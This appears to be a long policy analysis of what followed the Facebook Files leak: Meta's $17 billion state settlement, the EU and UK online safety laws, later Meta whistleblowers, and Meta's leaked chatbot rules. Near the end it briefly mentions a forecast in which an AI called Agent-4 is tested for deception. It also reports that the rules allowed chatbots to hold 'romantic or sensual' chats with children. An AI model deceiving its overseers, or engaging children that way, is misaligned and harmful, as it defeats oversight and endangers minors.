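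*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) and *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) both put the number of settling states at 47. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* puts it at 48 because it includes Texas, which joined through a parallel judgment. Texas is also why some reports put the deal at $17 billion and others at $18 billion. Only Florida and New Mexico stayed out. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, dismissed the money as "peanuts".

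### What Meta agreed to

The main terms apply automatically to users under 18, and several of them become stricter if Meta's competitors accept similar ones.

| Term | Meta alone | If competitors join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook together | One hour on each app |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of these two terms | Five years | Ten years |

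Teenagers need a parent's permission to lift the time limit or the overnight block. Meta must also silence most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and, during the school year, from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. It must offer a non-personalized feed, answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The court has also barred Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

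Some of the settlement's terms resemble legislation that Congress has failed to pass. The Kids Online Safety Act would let families switch off autoplay and recommendations, and Meta now has to offer both choices. The settlement also sets up a foundation to which Meta will give data for independent research, if users consent. Haugen had asked Congress for something similar in 2021. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Michigan Public that some of the changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation. One reason is the First Amendment. NetChoice persuaded judges to block much of California's design code for years, but Meta would find it hard to challenge terms it has just signed.

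The settlement's terms only partly match the leaked research. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers (California calls this a ban, Meta a default setting), although the company's own experiment found that hiding likes did not improve their overall well-being. The same research attributed harm to constant comparison with other people's best moments and to the Explore page of recommended posts. The settlement is less strict about these. Teenagers can choose a feed without recommendations, but Instagram will keep recommending posts to those who don't, unless a parent steps in.

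The time limit has gaps as well. The Kerr County Lead notes that messages, long videos and time spent in the settings don't count toward the two hours. The Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, reported that Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the deal but worried about ways around the parental controls. The biggest gap is that a 15-year-old who claims to be 25 escapes all of these rules. Meta therefore has to look for teenagers with false birthdays, and for children under 13, who shouldn't have accounts.

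An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. This may be one of the most useful terms, because after the Cambridge Analytica settlement, the FTC got its evidence against Meta largely from the assessor that the settlement had created and did not have to wait for another leak. Only the participating governments can enforce the new terms, so a parent who discovers that the overnight block doesn't work cannot sue Meta for breaking the agreement. Families and school districts keep the claims they already had.

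### The money and the competitors

Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, including Texas, and guarantees about $12.7 billion of it, in annual installments over ten years. The company made a profit of around $16 billion in one recent quarter, so the guaranteed money is about ten weeks' profit and an average installment is about one week's. Engstrom called the sum "hardly a body blow". The guaranteed money is also less than 1% of the $1.4 trillion that Meta said it stood to lose.

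Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, an overnight block and age checks, and each pay the states as much. Half of the money depends on YouTube and half on TikTok. Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) also lists Snap as a condition, but Meta's statement does not. These conditions give 52 attorneys general a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

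That is convenient for Meta, but its argument is sound. Teenagers who run out of time on Instagram can open TikTok, so a limit on one app may not reduce their total scrolling. The settlement addresses this by requiring moderate limits at once and stricter ones when other companies follow.

### Binding, but not yet in use

The order has bound Meta since August 2026. According to Reuters, it gives the company four months to offer a feed without personalization (until about the end of December 2026), six months to make most other changes (late February 2027) and a year to introduce the main age checks (late August 2027). The time limits on teenagers' use may therefore take effect six months before the age checks that stop teenagers from evading them.

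Anyone who was at least 13, the minimum age for an Instagram account, when the first article appeared had turned 18 by 13 September 2026. All the teenagers who were allowed to use Instagram when the Journal described its effects on them will therefore be adults before the first change is due. The order will protect only younger children, many of whom had not started school when Facebook's researchers wrote the slides.

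Meta did make some changes sooner. In 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which made teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default and restricted who could contact them. The states had already sued, and the pressure probably helped, but Meta could have reversed these changes at any time. The settlement now requires it to keep several of them.

### Where the evidence came from

The attorneys general started with Haugen's documents, though that alone does not show that the documents produced the settlement. Announcing the investigation in *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021), Tennessee's attorney general, Herbert Slatery, said that "Meta's own documents show" harm to young people, and he also cited press reports and testimony to Congress. The documents the public could read at that point were the ones Haugen had copied. Becker's Behavioral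 Health's *41 states sue Meta, alleging Facebook, Instagram harm children’s mental health* also traces the 2023 suit to an investigation that followed her documents.

Haugen's material stops in May 2021, when she left the company. Instagram released "Take a Break" that December, so nothing she photographed could have shown how few teenagers used it. The states needed to get evidence like that from Meta through discovery, the process in which each side in an American lawsuit must give the other the relevant documents it holds. Discovery also covers private emails and later studies that an employee browsing the internal network might never find. The leak helped by showing the states which teams, studies and executives to ask about.

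Discovery is limited because a company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. During the trial, the states complained that Meta had stretched this attorney-client privilege too far. Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial* reports that they asked the judge to make the company review all its privilege claims again. The judge raised the issue herself at the settlement hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. A judge later ordered Meta to review 300 documents again. In Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, the plaintiffs' lawyers point to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation for a document withheld under the privilege.

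The hats may have been only a joke, but a company that has had one leak has an obvious reason to involve lawyers in sensitive research, or not to do it at all. If other companies have learned that from the Facebook Files, future leaks may contain less of this research.

Investigators anywhere could have set up New Mexico's decoy accounts without help from inside Meta. The messages the accounts received from strangers were evidence of what a child might encounter on the apps. But to show that Meta knew what was happening to users and had misled people about it, New Mexico also needed evidence from the company.

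### Arturo Béjar

Béjar gave the states evidence of that kind in Oakland. He had run the engineering team responsible for Facebook's safety tools until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, after his teenage daughter received unwanted sexual messages there. He helped develop a survey that asked Instagram users what had happened to them in the past seven days. About one in eight of those aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance.

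Meta's published figures gave a very different impression because they measured prevalence, the share of all views that went to posts breaking its rules. Prevalence can be low even when bad experiences are frequent. If one in every 2,000 posts breaks the rules and a teenager sees 200 posts a day, her chance of seeing at least one such post in a week is about 50%. Harmful private messages also don't count toward the views of public posts, and many messages that upset a 14-year-old break no rule.

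Béjar sent his findings to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate. He described the findings to a Senate subcommittee in November 2023. In Oakland, according to Michigan Public, he testified that the company was obsessed with increasing its number of users. He also said its internal studies showed that young people had harmful experiences at much higher rates than it admitted publicly.

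The survey is better evidence for a deception case than the body image slide because it asked about recent events, while the research behind the slide asked people to judge whether an app had made their feelings worse. Self-reports can still be wrong, and people define an unwanted advance differently. But the states could compare the survey with what Meta had published and ask why parents had seen only the lower number. Béjar could also explain from experience what the company had done with the findings.

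Arturo Béjar's work at Instagram was independent of Haugen's leak. He testified to the Senate two weeks after the states sued, so his testimony could not have prompted their case, though it did strengthen it.

### Whether the states would have sued anyway

Some lawsuits would probably have come without Haugen. Attorneys general had objected to an Instagram for children months before the first article. Children under 13 were widely known to lie about their ages to get accounts, and the COPPA claims needed little more than that to begin. New Mexico's decoys would have worked without the leak. Meta's competitors are the best comparison because none of them had a leak like Haugen's. The Kentucky school district still sued TikTok, Snap and YouTube along with Meta, and The Kerr County Lead reports that Texas was due to take TikTok to trial over child safety in the autumn of 2026.

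The comparison is imperfect because those cases came after the leak, when lawyers had already seen from Meta's documents that a social media company might be studying the harm it did. In May 2021, before the leak, the attorneys general had objected to the children's app only by sending a letter. They announced their investigation 66 days after the first article and cited the leaked research, so the timing is hard to explain without the leak.

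Without the leak, the states would probably have sued later and focused more on privacy and predators and less on what Meta knew about teenagers' mental health. The length of the delay is very uncertain, but a year or two seems plausible. An attorney general can demand all of a company's research without knowing of a particular study, but needs some reason to think the demand is worth a fight.

More important for the forecast, the leak could affect only a small part of the elapsed time. It prompted the states to act in just over two months. The other 57 months were spent gathering documents, arguing about Section 230 and waiting for a trial date, and Meta, unlike OpenBrain, had a strong incentive to prolong that process.

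## The British and European laws

The statutes that people most often credit to Haugen are the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) and Britain's Online Safety Act. Both now bind Meta, but drafts of both existed before the Journal published its first article. They may therefore show what a leak adds to an existing bill, but they can't show that a leak makes governments start legislating.

| Step | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act |
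|---|---|---|
| Government publishes a draft | December 2020, 9 months before the first article | May 2021, 4 months before |
| Haugen testifies | 8 November 2021, day 56 | 25 October 2021, day 42 |
| Revised text | April 2022, 7 months after: negotiators reach agreement | March 2022, 6 months after: ministers introduce the bill |
| It becomes law | November 2022, 1 year 2 months after | October 2023, 2 years 1 month after |
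| Main duties begin for Facebook and Instagram | August 2023, 1 year 11 months after | March 2025 for illegal content and July 2025 for children, 3½ to 4 years after |

Both laws were drafted before the leak, so counting from the leak understates how long they took. From the first draft, the DSA took 32 months to reach its first duties, and the British law took 50 months to reach its duties on children. Britain had been debating the subject since before that draft. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a great deal of self-harm material on Instagram, killed herself in 2017, and the government set out its plans for an online safety regulator in 2019.

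### What Haugen asked for

Haugen spoke in London to a joint committee of MPs and peers examining the draft bill. The transcript in *Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill* (Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, 2021) shows that she repeatedly raised risk assessments, in which a company has to work out how its service might hurt people. The draft already required them, but Haugen was worried about their quality. She told the committee to specify how good an assessment must be, because "Facebook will give you a bad one if it can".

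An assessment could be misleading even if every statement in it were true. Haugen said the median person has a pretty good experience on Facebook, so the averages look fine. But she said Facebook could also sort Americans into hundreds of communities by their interests, and 4% of those communities were getting 80% of the misinformation about COVID-19. If the communities were equal in size, the average member of the worst-affected 4% received about 96 times as much of it as the average person in the other communities. She wanted the law to make companies report on such groups separately.

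She also wanted outsiders to see more of Facebook's data and research. Twitter at the time gave researchers a continuous feed of public posts, and she thought Facebook should do the same. She suggested that Facebook publish its internal research after a year's delay. Under that rule, the body image slide of November 2019 would have come out ten months before the Journal reported it.

Her favorite remedies did not involve deleting anything. For example, once two people in a row had reshared a post, Facebook could make the next person copy and paste it to pass it on. She said this would reduce misinformation as much as the company's entire fact-checking program, and would work in every language because it didn't require software to analyze the post's content.

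Finally, she thought the British draft was too narrow. It covered harm to individuals but not harm to society, such as ethnic violence, which she called a grave danger to democracy. It also left out paid advertising. Facebook charged less for adverts that people reacted to, and anger gets reactions easily, so she argued that the company was subsidizing hate.

Two weeks later Haugen told members of the European Parliament that the DSA could become a "global gold standard" if its rules on transparency, oversight and enforcement were strong. According to the European Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs*, she asked for a ban on manipulative designs and wanted individuals at the companies, not committees, to answer for their decisions. She warned against exemptions for media organizations and trade secrets.

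Some who shared Frances Haugen's concerns about Facebook did not want her advice on legislation. *Platform Regulation* (2021), from the European digital rights network EDRi, called her evidence a wake-up call, but said her ideas for Europe owed more to data science and years inside giant American platforms than to knowledge of public policy.

### The drafts and the final texts

If Haugen changed either law, the change should appear somewhere between the draft published before the leak and the final text.

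| Subject | Draft before the leak | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments (EU) | Yearly, on illegal content, basic rights and deliberate manipulation of the service | Also covers serious harm to mental well-being, whether or not anyone manipulates the service |
| Risk assessments (UK) | Required | Must be "suitable and sufficient" |
| Data for researchers (EU) | For academics whom regulators have vetted | Opens to some nonprofit researchers too, and adds access to public posts |
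| Data for researchers (UK) | The regulator must write a report on the subject | The same, though a separate 2025 law lets ministers create a right of access |
| Children (EU) | No separate article | A duty to protect their privacy and safety, and a ban on targeting adverts with their personal data |
| Children (UK) | Companies must assess and reduce risks to them | Adds age checks for pornography and for posts that promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders |
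| Ranking (EU) | The largest platforms must explain it and offer a version without profiling | Much the same, with the duty to explain extended to smaller platforms |
| Ranking (UK) | Companies must consider their algorithms when they assess risk | Much the same |

The EU's new wording on risk fits Haugen's evidence best. The Commission's draft treated harm to minors and public health mainly as something bad actors might cause by abusing a platform, for instance with fake accounts. Haugen described a company whose ordinary ranking formula harmed people unintentionally, and the final law covers that kind of harm. Parliament added users' well-being to its version in January 2022, two months after hearing her. But members had already tabled many amendments before the summer of 2021, so her testimony may only have helped an existing idea survive.

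In Britain, the most likely trace of the leak is the phrase "suitable and sufficient". Haugen asked the committee for a standard of quality and gave a vivid reason for it, and the bill that ministers introduced five months later included this one. But the phrase comes from British workplace safety law, which has long required employers to make suitable and sufficient assessments of risk. William Perrin and Lorna Woods of the foundation Carnegie UK had been urging the government since 2018 to model online regulation on that law.

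Some of Haugen's requests failed. The British law still covers only harm to individuals. In the EU, platforms can still object to a researcher's request by arguing that it would expose trade secrets, and the DSA fines companies but not their executives. The EU did leave out the media exemption she feared. The ranking rules, her main concern, changed least, partly because the Commission's 2020 proposal already included many of them.

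### Influence or publicity

British ministers adopted 66 of the joint committee's recommendations on the Online Safety Bill, according to WiredGov's *Government responds to Joint Committee's recommended improvements to Online Safety Bill* (2022). In a parliamentary answer (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*), a minister said the committee's report had "significantly influenced the final Bill" and gave four main examples. The government had written priority offences into the bill itself, extended it to scam adverts and dedicated pornography sites, and created new communications offences, including cyberflashing (sending someone unwanted sexual images).

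None of those four needed the Facebook documents. Scam adverts come closest, because Haugen had asked for the bill to cover paid advertising. But she complained about cheap, angry adverts, and the government acted only on fraud, which another witness, the consumer finance journalist Martin Lewis, had campaigned about for years.

The committee heard from many people besides Haugen. Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2021), in *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee*, counted more than 50 witnesses and over 230 pieces of written evidence. Finextra's *Joint committee recommends major changes to Online Safety Bill* lists Molly Russell's father among the witnesses, along with Sophie Zhang, an earlier Facebook whistleblower. In September 2022 the coroner at Molly's inquest found that online material had contributed to her death. That finding explains the later British rules on self-harm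 and children at least as well as anything Haugen leaked.

Haugen also contributed more than publicity. Baroness Kidron, a peer who had led the campaign for the British children's code that California copied, told her in the hearing that the documents were new mainly because they showed Facebook's employees repeatedly proposing ways to reduce harms that many people had been describing for years. Such proposals are useful to legislators because a company can usually object that a bill's demands are technically impossible, but this is hard to believe when its own engineers have already designed the remedy and sometimes tested it. British MPs evidently thought Haugen had more to offer, since Streetguide's *Online Safety Bill* (2022) lists her as a witness again in May 2022, when a Commons committee was going through the bill.

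The statements from Brussels are weaker evidence. The European Parliament's *Frances Haugen shows need for democratic rules for the online world* reports that Anna Cavazzini, who chaired the lead committee, said the Facebook Files showed that self-regulation did not work. But she was already working on a law based on that belief. The Parliament's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen testifies in Parliament on 8 November* reports that Christel Schaldemose, its chief negotiator on the DSA, arranged to speak to the press beside Haugen after the hearing, but politicians gain from appearing with a famous witness whether or not she has changed their minds.

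There is even less sign that the leak sped up either law. In July 2021, before the first article, the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill received a deadline of 10 December, and it published its report on 14 December. Despite public alarm about Instagram, the bill took 19 months to get through Parliament. In that time Britain had three prime ministers, and the government dropped the bill's duties on legal material that might harm adults.

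The DSA can be compared with the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission proposed on the same day in December 2020. That law deals with competition among large technology companies, to which Haugen's documents had little relevance. Negotiators agreed on it in March 2022, a month before the DSA. The DSA was longer and more disputed, so without the leak it might have fallen further behind. But if the leak had sped it up by many months, it would probably have been agreed first.

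Table.Media's *Haugen hearing in the EP* (2021) included a headline with the question of whether this was "a Snowden moment for the DSA". When Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance in June 2013, the EU had been working for 17 months on its general privacy law, now the GDPR. An early version had restricted companies from handing Europeans' data to foreign authorities, but the Commission removed this restriction after American lobbying. Parliament's lead committee put it back four months after the leak, and a weaker version is in the law today. Even so, governments did not agree on the whole law until December 2015. The leak's effect on the text is easier to trace than anything Haugen achieved in Brussels, because the leak concerned the same practice that the removed article would have restricted.

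These cases suggest that a leak can influence legislation more easily when a draft already exists. A committee with the power to amend the draft is already meeting, officials have settled its legal basis, and a useful change may take only one sentence. Blackburn and Blumenthal had none of this when they began work on the Kids Online Safety Act, and they had to find a majority for the whole idea of a duty of care. An existing draft also limits what a leak can change. Haugen could persuade legislators to assess risks more strictly, but she could not turn the British bill into a law about social division.

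Haugen's timing was also lucky. If she had come forward in 2019, there would have been no draft to amend, and if she had waited until 2024, both laws would have been finished.

### How the laws bind a platform

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. Facebook and Instagram both qualify. Each has to go through the same cycle:

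1. It assesses its risks every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.
2. It takes reasonable measures against the risks it has found.
3. It pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year.
4. It publishes the assessment and the audit, with confidential parts removed.

The European Commission enforces these duties on the largest platforms. It can open an investigation and then send the company preliminary findings, a formal accusation that the company may answer. The Commission can close the case by making the company's commitments binding or by deciding that the company has broken the law. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or roughly $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

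Britain's law also makes companies assess and reduce their risks, but it doesn't require a yearly outside audit. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information and bring in an expert to examine a company. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For Meta, the maximum is roughly $20 billion. Prosecutors can also charge senior managers in some circumstances, for instance over failures to give Ofcom information. That is closer to the personal accountability Haugen wanted than anything in the DSA.

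California tried to require similar risk assessments, but judges blocked the requirement because it probably violated the First Amendment. No European court is known to have struck down the EU or British requirements. This may be the largest practical difference between the American and European responses to the leak. A company in Europe now has to write down what it knows about the dangers it creates and show it to a regulator, though it can still write a bad assessment, as Haugen predicted.

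### Enforcement against Meta

By early December 2026, one DSA case had led to new obligations for Meta. The European Commission opened it on 30 April 2024 and issued preliminary findings in October 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta then offered changes, and the Commission made them legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, which puts the deadline at the end of March 2027.

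Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) adds that Meta will remove messages suggesting that they consult a lawyer first, and will let them attach files when they appeal a post's removal. These are real improvements and count as binding action. But they took 31 months, and the leaked research had little to do with reporting forms.

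In its October 2025 findings, the Commission also accused Meta of making it too hard for researchers to get public data, which was one of Haugen's main subjects. The commitments the Commission announced in November cover reporting and appeals, but not researchers' access to data.

A second case is much closer to the subject of the leak. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reported that on 10 July 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Instagram and Facebook break the DSA because their design encourages addictive use, especially among children and vulnerable adults. *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive* (Hutchinson, 2026) names endless scrolling and autoplay among the features at issue. Haugen had told the London committee that Facebook's large surveys found "problematic use", the company's term for addiction, in 5.8% to 8%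 of 14-year-olds. She guessed that the real figure was 15% or 20%, since the surveys counted only those who admitted it. The Commission accused Meta over the same problem nearly five years after the first article, and the accusation doesn't yet oblige the company to change anything.

The third case concerns fraud. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam adverts, which had appeared on their screens billions of times. Part of the evidence came from Meta's yearly risk assessments. Meta had identified the risk in them, and the Commission found that the risk had remained largely unchanged through the first four reports. The Commission could make that comparison only because the DSA required Meta to write the reports.

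The Commission is not known to have fined Meta under the DSA, but it did fine X €120 million in December 2025. The slow pace has a defensible reason, because a company facing a fine of several billion dollars should be able to see the evidence and reply. Meta can do both in the scam case, and can also challenge any final decision in court.

Britain has done less so far. On 6 October 2026, five years and three weeks after the first article, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it. *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act* (Fox, 2026) describes Instants as a feature for disappearing content that came out in May. Ofcom is checking whether Meta's assessment was "suitable and sufficient", according to *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature*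 (The News International, 2026). Ministers added that wording after the joint committee's inquiry, and it is now the test Meta has to meet.

Meta says it assessed the feature and told Ofcom about it before the launch (Loupia, 2026, *Instagram*). If so, the dispute will be about whether the assessment was good enough, which Ofcom can decide without proving that Instants has harmed any child.

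## Later leaks from Meta

Haugen found so much to copy in 2021 because Facebook employed researchers who looked for harm and let colleagues in unrelated jobs read their reports. Meta later restricted both the research and access to it, and in 2025 six current and former employees described the restrictions to Congress. That summer Reuters also published Meta's leaked rules for its AI chatbots, and several authorities responded faster than they had to the Facebook Files.

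### Research after 2021

On 15 September 2021, two days after the first article, Zuckerberg emailed two senior executives to suggest that the company do less research of this kind. He cited Apple as a company that didn't seem to study such things, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*, which described the emails after their release in 2026. Apple mainly sells devices and has no equivalent of Instagram, so it has much less to study. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that in September 2021 he also asked his senior managers whether to stop researching harm to users' mental health. Meta continued the research but made it harder to do and to share.

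In October Facebook restricted access to some of its internal discussion groups about safety. According to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*, the company said that leaks made its teams less effective and could put employees working on sensitive subjects at risk. In November The Verge's *Meta facebook leak lockdown* (2021) reported that 10 of the 70 talks already approved for an internal research conference had to pass a second, stricter review. Senior leaders also slowed the circulation of safety research, even within private groups.

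Some researchers now had to separate what their data supported from their own opinions. That is good scientific practice, and it might have prevented the loosely worded slide headlines that Facebook had just spent weeks explaining.

Other changes are harder to defend. Six weeks after the leak, Meta tightened its rules for research on sensitive topics such as children, race and harassment, according to *Meta suppressed children’s safety research, four whistleblowers claim*. Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers in their work, which might let the company withhold the results from a court as privileged. It also suggested that they write more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

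### The virtual reality researchers

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former Meta researchers, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Blackburn on 9 September 2025, the day after The Washington Post reported their allegations. Both had studied safety in virtual reality (VR), where people wear headsets and meet as animated figures. Meta had fired Sattizahn in 2024, and Savage had left in 2023. Sattizahn (2025) later told the senators, in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, that he, Savage and four other researchers had given Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

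Sattizahn said in his prepared testimony, *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), that after Haugen's leak Meta required researchers on sensitive subjects to get an assigned lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports. By his account, Meta could rule out a topic or question, halt a study that was going badly for the company, and soften or delete findings in finished reports. He also said Meta made outside contractors hold users' accounts of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

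One of Sattizahn's own surveys found that 44% of VR users had experienced some harm in the past three weeks. Much of this was rudeness, which 39% reported, but 14% reported physical sexual advances, and 23% of women reported verbal ones, compared with 9% of men. Like Béjar's Instagram survey, this one asked about recent events, but Sattizahn's statement gives no sample size. The survey also found that harm in VR had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Lawyers then told him to remove questions about psychological harm from future surveys. He recalled that one lawyer agreed the order was ridiculous but said they had to follow it.

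Savage (2025), *Statement of Cayce Savage*, described Meta as uninterested in listening to its users. Savage told the senators that when she took on children's safety in 2022, eight years after Meta bought its headset business, she was the only researcher studying it in the company's VR software. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), she proposed a study of how to establish users' real ages. Meta's chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, and then someone canceled it without explanation. Savage inferred, plausibly, that the motive was to protect Meta's usage figures, which would have fallen if accurate ages had forced it to close many accounts.

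The most disputed incident took place in Germany, where Meta resumed selling headsets in 2022 after a two-year ban over its handling of data. Sattizahn's team interviewed a mother and her teenage son at home. The son said that strangers in VR had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was about eight or nine. Sattizahn testified that Meta had the team delete its notes and recordings. PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025) reports that the final report left out the teenager's specific allegations.

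### Meta's denial

Meta's spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She said Meta had never banned all research on children under 13, and that privacy law requires a company to delete data about them if it lacks a parent's verified consent. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. The company also denied that lawyers edited results, and said it had made changes for quality and accuracy. Savage (2025) disputed that explanation in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*.

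Sattizahn answered that the team had not interviewed the younger boy or collected anything that could identify him, and that the mother had consented to the discussion. Meta's privacy argument is stronger than he suggests, because a recording made in a family's home could well identify a child his brother describes. But privacy law can explain only why Meta deleted the recording, since the report could still have said, without names, that a family had described strangers propositioning a young child.

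That omission mattered because Meta's researchers had to delete their underlying data within 90 days. Sattizahn said that if a lawyer removed a slide from the report, the finding would soon exist only in the researchers' memories.

The District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over Instagram and teenagers' mental health supplied evidence that did not depend on the whistleblowers. The District's attorney general had obtained four messages from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers discussed lawyers' advice, and Meta demanded them back as privileged. In her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (D.C. Superior Court, 23 October 2025), Judge Yvonne Williams described two that relayed advice to remove passages about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators might use them. A third concerned efforts to block or redesign research on mental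 health because of lawsuits.

Attorney-client privilege doesn't protect advice that helps a client commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to think this exception applied, and ordered Meta to hand over the documents within a week. She noted that Meta had not disputed the messages' accuracy. She added in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

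Other judges have been more cautious. In January 2026 a federal judge in California decided that the exception did not cover certain documents about Meta's research on young users, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). In July the District's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's ruling, but only because it was not a "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). A ruling can survive that test even if the appeals judges would have decided differently.

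The evidence that Meta's lawyers shaped sensitive research is strong. It comes from six sworn accounts and from messages in Meta's files. The evidence that Meta destroyed findings depends more on the whistleblowers.

Congress responded quickly to the VR disclosures but has not imposed binding requirements on Meta. Eight days after the hearing, senators demanded all of Meta's internal research on safety risks and on users under 13, according to the Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025). Federal regulators had also received the leaked documents (The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025)), but no agency is publicly known to have penalized Meta over them.

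Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, had even less visible effect. She testified to the Senate in April 2025 about advertising aimed at teenagers, among other subjects. In September Senators Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley wrote to Meta about such advertising, but no binding action is known to have followed.

### Learning not to look

These disclosures support an uncomfortable argument against leaks, which is that they discourage companies from studying the harm they do. An employee can leak such a study, and a state can use it to prove that the company knew. Exposure therefore punishes the company that did the research, and its competitors learn not to do their own. Zuckerberg's remark about Apple follows this reasoning. Sattizahn says lawyers gave him a similar explanation dozens of times, telling him that certain data was too risky to have because an outside audit would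 show that Meta knew.

One could reply that research continued. Sattizahn accepts that Meta ran many of the studies Stone mentioned, and says he and the other whistleblowers did a good number of them. Even under the restrictions, he measured how often users were harassed. Meta's controls on research also failed to prevent further disclosures, because they gave employees something new to report.

Courts can also penalize concealment. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence, and if it deliberately destroys electronic records, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable to the company. The day after Williams's ruling, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Alleged Atty-Advice Fraud* (Atkins, 2025) reported that families and other plaintiffs in California wanted the federal court to sanction Meta.

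But those penalties work much better against destroying evidence than against never collecting it. A court can punish a company for deleting a survey, but it will rarely find out that someone removed a question before the survey began. Negligence law helps somewhat, because a jury can hold a company responsible for a danger it should have discovered. The European and British laws help more, because they require companies to assess risks whether or not they want to know about them.

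It is unclear how far other companies have learned the same lesson. Drawing on his time at Sony PlayStation and conversations with people at companies such as Google, Sattizahn told the Senate that the deference to lawyers was "pure Meta". But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which asked the appeals court to reverse Williams, cites a 2023 guide for corporate lawyers on how to avoid creating the "Internal Document from Hell", so lawyers at many companies evidently worry about what employees write down.

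The risk also applies to the *AI 2027* forecast, in which the whistleblower has a memo to leak only because OpenBrain let its researchers test Agent-4 for deception and record the results.

### The chatbot rules

The second leak of 2025 involved internal rules rather than research. On 14 August, Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Horwitz, who had moved from the Journal to Reuters, explained in a Tech Policy Press interview, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta’s Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that staff and contractors consulted the document when deciding which chatbot answers were acceptable.

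The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but some of the answers they permitted to younger children came close to that. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, according to the Reuters article that Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

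Meta removed the passages allowing its chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent questions in early August, before the public knew about the rules. The company confirmed that the document was genuine, and its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. Other passages that Reuters had asked about stayed in place, and Meta would not release the new version, so outsiders could not check what had changed. Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers (The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025)).

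Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry on the first day. In his letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) asked for every draft of the rules, the names of those who approved them, and anything Meta had told regulators about chatbot safety. He set a deadline of 19 September and told the company to preserve its records. Also on the first day, Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*.

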